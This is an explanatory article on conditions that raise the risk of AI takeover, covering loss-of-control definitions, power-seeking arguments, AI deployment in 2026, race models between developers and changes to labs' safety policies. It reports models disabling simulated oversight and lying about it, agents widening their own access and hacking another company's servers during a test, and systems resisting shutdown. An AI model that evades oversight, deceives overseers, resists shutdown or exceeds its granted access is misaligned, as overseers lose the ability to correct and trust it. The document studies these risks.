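# Conditions that raise the risk of AI takeover when systems are widely deployed

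## What AI takeover means and what counts as a condition that raises its risk

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive control over the world's future and humans cannot take it back. The idea has been familiar in fiction since at least 1920, when Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* depicted a revolt of manufactured workers. Founders of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener also raised related worries. Researchers today mostly consider less dramatic scenarios. In one, AI systems that run the logistics, banking and weapons of several large states begin to act on goals nobody gave them, and no group of people can switch them off. In another, AI systems gain control without a revolt, as firms and ministries hand over one decision after another until the people nominally in charge can neither manage without the systems nor overrule them.

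Much of the debate about AI takeover is about how capable AI systems will become and whether their goals will match ours. A good part of it is also about who builds the systems and under what pressure, what they can access, how many run at once, and who monitors them. These circumstances matter because the same model may be close to harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

### Loss of control

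Takeover is the extreme case of a broader category, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A single system running on rented servers that engineers could neither find nor delete would fit this definition but would not be a takeover, because it would decide very little of what happens in the world.

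Loss of control is active when AI systems undermine control, for instance when a system disables its monitoring and copies itself to machines its developer does not know about. It is passive when people hand control over. For example, a central bank could let an AI system set interest rates for so long that its staff can no longer judge the system's decisions or make their own. Bengio and colleagues analyze only the active kind, but either could end in takeover.

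*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreement on how intelligent a system must be before the term applies, or on whether the loss has to be permanent. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended, which, read literally, happens all the time. The playbook proposes sorting events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Its scale runs from "deviation", which is harmful but easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. Takeover lies at the strict end, but it covers more than the playbook's example of a strict case, human extinction. It also includes futures in which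 people survive without power, which the playbook leaves out because they are too uncertain to place on the scale.

### Misalignment, power-seeking and deployment

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead of collecting it. The agent had learned to reach a location, because training never separated that goal from collecting the coin. A poorly chosen goal can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that its answers were correct, without making them more accurate.

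Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence because they help with many different goals. An agent that opened extra computing accounts in case it needed them later would be seeking power in a small way, as would one that blocked its own shutdown to finish a task. Researchers have seen the second kind of behavior in laboratory tests. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done.

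A misaligned system might seek power even if nobody designed it to. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and that a system can't reach any goal once someone has switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, for a capable enough system, this reasoning extends to taking over the world. Against this, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that the human drive to dominate is a product of natural selection and that an AI need not share it, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun sees no reason for anyone to build such drives into a machine. The dispute is unresolved. It bears mainly on active loss of control, because people can hand over control to systems that never sought it.

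AI takeover also differs from people using AI to seize power. If a general stages a coup with obedient drones, the result may be just as lasting, but a human controls it. The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately releases a system. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might do so from malice, because they think less human control would be good, or out of emotional attachment to AI systems. If nobody could restrain the system afterwards, including the person who released it, that would be loss of control whatever the motive.

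Deployment means putting a system to real use. It includes both releasing a chatbot to the public and internal deployment, in which a company uses a model only in-house, perhaps to write its own software. An internally deployed model may have a great deal of access within the company before any customer sees it.

### Three things loss of control would need

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would all have to be present for active loss of control. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying themselves to new hardware. They must have a harmful propensity, a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control. And people must deploy them in an enabling environment, where they "have or can gain" the access and opportunity to cause harm.

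The third factor, the environment, is a recent addition. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed two key requirements, capabilities and their use to undermine control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, also uses only capabilities and propensities. Naming the environment separately is useful because a company may be unable to tell whether its model is misaligned but can still decide what to connect it to. Stix and colleagues base their approach on this distinction, setting aside the "intrinsic" factors, capabilities and propensities, as too poorly understood and concentrating on the "extrinsic" ones.

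A formula, which is not in Bengio and colleagues' text, makes the logic easier to see. Write C for sufficient capabilities, H for harmful propensity, E for an enabling environment and L for active loss of control. If L requires all three, then

P(L) ≤ P(C) × P(H given C) × P(E given C and H).

In an invented example where the three terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of loss of control is at most 3%. If careless deployment doubles the last term to 0.6, that maximum doubles to 6%, even though the systems' capabilities and alignment haven't changed.

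The words "can gain" make the last term depend on the first, though, because a system that can persuade an administrator or break into a server can widen its own access. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents widened their own access when they found an unexpected way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. This falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but it suggests that careful deployment protects less as systems grow more capable, because they can get outside the setting people chose for them.

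Experts disagree about all three factors. Some who find loss of control implausible think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some researchers, by contrast, consider human extinction a plausible outcome.

Most of the conditions that writers on AI risk discuss act on the third factor, the environment. They concern what a system can reach, how many copies of it are running, and whether people could notice and respond to a problem. Competition between developers is the exception because it can affect all three factors. Bengio and colleagues note that deployers may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Competition can also speed up the growth of capabilities and shorten the time a developer spends finding and correcting harmful propensities before release.

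### Conditions and causes

A risk-raising condition is a feature of the circumstances in which AI is built or used that makes takeover more likely than it would be with the same system in other circumstances. Suppose one copy of a model answers customers' questions about late parcels, while another manages a company's cloud-computing account and can start new machines and move files between them. Both have the same training and the same flaws, including a tendency to avoid being shut down. The first copy can do very little to act on that tendency, but the second could try to copy itself to another machine.

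The definition is comparative, so it doesn't measure how large the risk is. A setting could multiply the chance of takeover by ten and still leave it tiny. The definition also has to be broadened somewhat to cover competition, because a race can change which system gets built. In that case, the fair comparison is between the same developer, with the same technology available, with and without close rivals.

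A condition makes takeover more likely without setting it off. Similarly, open watertight doors don't sink a ship by themselves, but they may determine whether it stays afloat if the hull is torn. Stix and colleagues draw much the same distinction for AI. In a "state of vulnerability", advanced systems have, or could get, enough resources, access and capability to cause loss of control. A "catalyst" sets events going, and it can be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning a fault that involves no misaligned goal. They argue that society will probably reach the state of vulnerability because the economic and strategic incentives to give AI wider access are growing, and that a catalyst would then be hard to avoid indefinitely because nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance. The argument is theoretical, and they attach no probabilities to it. Its weakest point is perhaps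 the last step, since ordinary faults are certain to occur but a fault that ends in lasting loss of control is much less likely.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A condition can be present for years without any harm, just as a ship can make many crossings with its doors open, so the absence of past harm shows little about whether the condition is safe. The presence of a condition also doesn't show that disaster is coming. To judge how much a condition matters, researchers have to rely largely on models, experiments and comparable cases elsewhere.

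### How widely AI is in use in late 2026

OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that by early December ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers.

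Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the survey. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a US Census Bureau figure of 25.0% of American establishments, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that the share among firms with 250 or more employees was 40.7% in October. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. This wide use did not yet amount to heavy reliance, since the same executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week using AI themselves, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

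Consumer products have meanwhile moved from answering questions to taking actions. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and extended them to its $20 plan on December 2. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them, and that they compete with Meta's Muse and a similar agent from the startup Instinct. They can also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Some checks remain. For instance, in one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has become cheaper, but requests a refund only after the user approves. Dots are on by default on the company's Enterprise plan.

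Internal deployment has gone further. In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase, according to Salvatico (2026) in *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa*. Anthropic published that figure with a warning about the risk of losing control of future models. By September, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

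### The five conditions

Writers on AI risk point to five conditions that could make takeover more likely. Developers and states may sacrifice safety for speed when they are racing for the gains of being first. Deployers may give systems broad affordances (the tools, channels and resources they can use to affect the world) and broad permissions (what they may do with these without asking), so a misaligned system could do a lot before anyone stepped in. Very large numbers of copies may share one model, training process or supplier, which makes correlated failure possible (many systems failing in the same way at once). Human oversight (people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time) may weaken as the volume of AI work outgrows the number of people able to check it. Institutions may come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive,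 even after they noticed that something was wrong.

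## How competition between developers affects safety: models and an experiment

No race to very powerful AI has yet finished, so most research on how competition affects safety uses game theory. A modeller specifies each developer's options and goals, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. If all developers would prefer a slower, safer race but none will slow down alone, competition creates extra danger even when every developer fully understands the risk.

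Most of these models have a single bad outcome, called a disaster, a catastrophe or "doom". An AI takeover would count, but so might a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help. The models are therefore only indirectly relevant to takeover. They show which features of a race push developers toward risk, and under what assumptions.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

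A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by a lot, so skimping on safety does little to help a team win.

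Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

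s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ/(en) is above 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams raises it because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows every team's capability. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

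| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team always wins, but it can take full precautions only if its lead is large. If the lead is narrow, it has to drop most of them to stay ahead.

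Both patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak, risk-taking team is less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

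Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the result about knowledge to a strong assumption. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, so two teams that find they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut safety. Emery and colleagues allowed for luck by adding a measure of "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the original model, decisiveness is infinite. When it is finite, learning about rivals makes teams race harder if they are close and relax if they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, and it is often safer when decisiveness is moderate.

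Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes riskier as more of the danger comes from the losers. This is partly because teams that lag tend to take fewer precautions, and partly because each team can rely on others' precautions when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

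The economist Mattias Polborn has worked on two models that give opposite answers about how competition affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, which for AI means how much the system may do independently. Looser restrictions make the player stronger in the contest that follows, but past some unknown threshold the technology destroys everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, so all players end up with the same restrictions, and the player keenest to win determines how loose they can be.

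In this model, the worst case is a contest between two rivals. With more players, a little extra strength is less likely to change who wins, so players are less tempted to drop restrictions. This result depends on the prize being small relative to the catastrophe. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, adding a third player reduces the temptation only if the player who most values winning still values it less than avoiding the catastrophe. And if a small technical edge is almost sure to decide the contest, all players drop all restrictions, however little they value the prize.

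Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found instead that having more competitors increases the danger. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does.

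The two results differ because safety is modeled differently. In Polborn's earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions is that they weaken a developer in the contest, while here every dollar or chip spent on safety can't go into speed. Real developers face both trade-offs, because they decide what to let a system do and how many researchers and how much computing power to give to safety work. Neither model is enough to establish whether one more rival raises or lowers the risk, but in both, a lone developer is safer than two.

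In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can either raise or lower the chance of doom. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend on both speed and safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A limit on computing power could then reduce safety, and Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

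### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Their model also has a critical market size. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below that size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example, which is not in the paper, shows how this can be rational. Suppose that a safe win is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe costs it 30, and whoever builds AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. The winner can expect

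0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

If nobody built AGI, every firm would get 0, which is better than the −2 each can expect from racing. But if a rival goes ahead, a firm that stays out faces the same 30% chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so it can expect −9. A firm therefore does better by racing if someone is going to build AGI anyway. Dziuda offers this as a way to understand company leaders who warn about advanced AI while building it, and Bueno de Mesquita adds that such leaders may sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry.

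The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the advantage of winning. If the catastrophe means a loss of 300 instead of 30, the winner expects −83 and the loser −90, and the advantage is still 7. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and derives it in a model where two players choose when to deploy. The "suicide region" in Tan's model is the set of conditions under which players deploy although the expected result is negative. It grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because the expected result falls while the players remain just as willing to deploy. Tan also expects that smaller disasters wouldn't deter them, since the winner would still take nearly everything. The two remedies in the model are an agreement to share the prize and liability that falls on the deploying party alone, which doesn't cancel.

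The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the rival will go ahead no matter what. If a firm's restraint made its rival more careful, catastrophe would be more likely if the firm raced than if it held back, so the risk would no longer cancel out when comparing the two choices. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this model covers players who have not yet started to race, whereas in a race already under way each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

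### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026) quantifies these incentives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If a catastrophe occurs at any lab, which Gan interprets as misalignment leading to a loss of control, all three lose everything they stood to gain.

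The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), which here is about 11%. Stronger AI models raise the hazard, as does training a model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers the hazard at every later stage, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

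Competition speeds the labs up for two reasons. First, a lab that goes faster adds to a hazard that all three labs share, but it takes only a third of the added hazard into account (the hazard externality). Second, the labs compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. Gan sets the strength of this contest so that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win the prize 55% of the time.

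A lab that accepts one more month of delay loses 0.25% to discounting, because later profits are worth less, and about 2.5% in lost chances at the prize, or 2.75% in total. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard it avoids, it considers the month worthwhile only if the delay cuts the industry's hazard by three times that total, about 8.3%. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff, all labs slow down together and none loses ground, so the month is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%.

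| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are judgments about a scenario, not forecasts. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would change if real labs raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe under racing, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, still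 a large improvement but a much smaller one in percentage points.

The slowdown may also be unrealistically long. A lab that puts 0.06% of its computing power into capability research has almost stopped doing it, and it is hard to picture an industry holding to that for years. If the rule can delay takeoff by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. The benefit depends entirely on safety research making good progress in the extra time. Without that progress, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's calibration neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down at all.

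If only one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, it achieves about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. The others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with everything else the labs have at stake. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

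Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness if labs can still choose their own speed. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%, they put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance is 4.1%. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race.

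It is less clear which of the two forces does more harm. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing only the hazard externality lowers it to 33%. Each force makes the other's effect worse, so the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. That share averages 65% over the two orders, but 44% in the case that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

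Requiring every lab to publish its capability findings immediately would remove both forces. All labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so its share of the benefits of speed would be no larger than its share of the danger. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone setting that pace.

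This is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a team learns how far its rivals have got, while in Gan's it receives their work. Gan calls immediate and complete publication an ideal. A lab that publishes after some months still has a head start, and one that keeps part of its research secret has a reason to speed up again. Published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. They would also reach people who might misuse them, and a fuller account would have to weigh that risk.

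### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

The labs in Gan's model each choose one speed and keep to it. In practice, a developer might slow down only if others do, which works only if it can tell whether they have. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem with a model of two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop. Stopping is permanent, and a firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has built. The danger ends only when both have stopped.

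If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. The limit is the point where a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival stayed at its present level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, having nothing more to gain, so neither has a reason to go further. Competition still pushes the technology at least as far as the point where a monopolist would begin to stop, and possibly further, but not indefinitely.

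This logic is weaker when each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the news travels very slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind its rival for a long time while the danger continues, so it may do better to keep going. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. If news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop (given a technical condition on their profits), but each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. They therefore overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

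Distrust can have the same effect as slow detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and faster detection has two opposing effects. A firm that stops first loses less because its rival finds out sooner, but waiting for the rival to stop first also becomes more attractive.

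Permanent stopping is a strong assumption, since a lab that pauses can usually start again. The same two economists relaxed this assumption a month later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their new model, firms can pause and resume while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. "Pacing" means keeping capabilities level with safety.

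Let λ be the effective hazard of racing, g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which that profit falls as a rival's capability grows. Two thresholds then separate the possible outcomes.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The growth both firms would give up by pacing is worth more to them than the safety.
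- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. The danger is so great that a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

With the sample values g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Higher danger favours restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's it deters nobody. The results differ mostly because firms expect different things from their own restraint. When the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model slows, it lowers the danger at once, and its rival may start pacing too after catching up. In Tan's model, a player that slows expects to lose the race and face the catastrophe anyway. A follower also keeps earning profits in Fudenberg and Koh's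 model but gets next to nothing in Tan's.

The middle range is perhaps the most worrying, because firms there could end up racing although all of them would prefer to pace. Secrecy also matters in this range. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that see a rival's model only when the rival releases it. The longer a firm can keep a stronger model in-house, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and beyond a certain delay pacing breaks down. If the hazard is high enough, firms can keep pacing however long the delay, though racing remains a possible equilibrium. The analysis assumes that an unreleased model creates no danger. That assumption is doubtful because a system deployed internally can have broad access within the company, so secrecy may do more harm than the analysis suggests.

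The models disagree less about the effects of information than they first appear to. In a race decided by small leads, knowing how close a rival is can cause a developer to speed up. But two developers can more easily keep to a slower pace if each knows whether the other is doing so.

### When firms wait too long

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product in either of two periods. A firm that releases early gains market share, and everyone learns from its experience whether the technology is safe. A firm that waits can run imperfect tests before releasing. The two firms' technologies may be similar, so each firm can learn about its own from what happens to the other's.

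If tests are good and the advantage of moving first is large, both firms may release too early. Similar technologies make this more likely. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, and releasing first is worth more when the rival's product would succeed than when it would fail. (Similar systems can also fail at the same time, but that danger depends more on how many copies are running.) In some cases a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this race "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out.

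When tests are poor, competition can instead delay release. Each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, so one or both hold back, even though they would earn more in total if both released. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At still higher risk, neither would release early, with or without competition.

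"Too late" in this model means too late for the firms' joint profits, so it doesn't follow that waiting raises the risk of takeover. A firm exposes nobody to its system while it waits, although people also learn less from real use. The model also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and prevent further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not an AI takeover, which is by definition irreversible. If one firm's experiment ended in a takeover, a rival could do little with what it learned.

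### An experiment with 338 people

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

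A player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The rules were otherwise the same for everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither was confirmed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, the two that the registered test compared. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

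The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onward. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had played Unsafe than after the opponent had played Safe. The odds were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest statistical models, with the other variables at their baseline values. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

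The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but when both players had just played safe, this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The difference also depended on the player's own choice in the previous round. Race winners had made more unsafe choices on average than losers, as expected in a game where unsafe choices move a player forward faster. All of these findings are exploratory and need a new experiment designed to test them. The response to an opponent's last move is the best candidate for such a test because it held up in every specification the researchers tried.

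The experiment also differs from the formal models in who bears the risk. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas a catastrophe in the models of Gan, Tan and the others strikes everyone, including careful developers. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when one player's risk-taking endangers the rest. They might take fewer risks because others could be hurt, or more because being careful would no longer protect them. The participants also weren't running companies, with boards, investors and safety staff to answer to. The results do suggest that people can copy a rival's risk-taking even when the rival's choices don't endanger them.

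## What competition has done to safety practice in companies and governments

The race models predict that a developer with close rivals will drop precautions that slow it down, unless its rivals face the same limits. By late 2026, companies and governments had produced enough public evidence to compare with that prediction, mostly safety policies, announcements about delayed models and a few open disputes. Policies are imperfect evidence of practice, since a company may fail to follow a policy it has published or keep following one it has deleted.

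### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready if a model passed a certain level of capability. If it couldn't have them ready in time, the original text required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

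Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, removed that requirement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever other companies do separately from those it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It won't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

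Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, argues, much as the race models do, that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

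An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. These situations mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
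| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the case that worries the modellers most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in that case too, but it has not promised to. The policy requires Anthropic to wait, except when rivals are close and their safeguards are weak or unknown. It doesn't require the company to relax its own safeguards when a rival moves first.

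OpenAI had taken a different approach in April 2025, when it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. In August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

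People who follow Anthropic disagree about how much it gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes an acknowledgement that readers could easily take the old policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One participant replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy that way more than a dozen times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some of them now give no weight to any lab's commitments.

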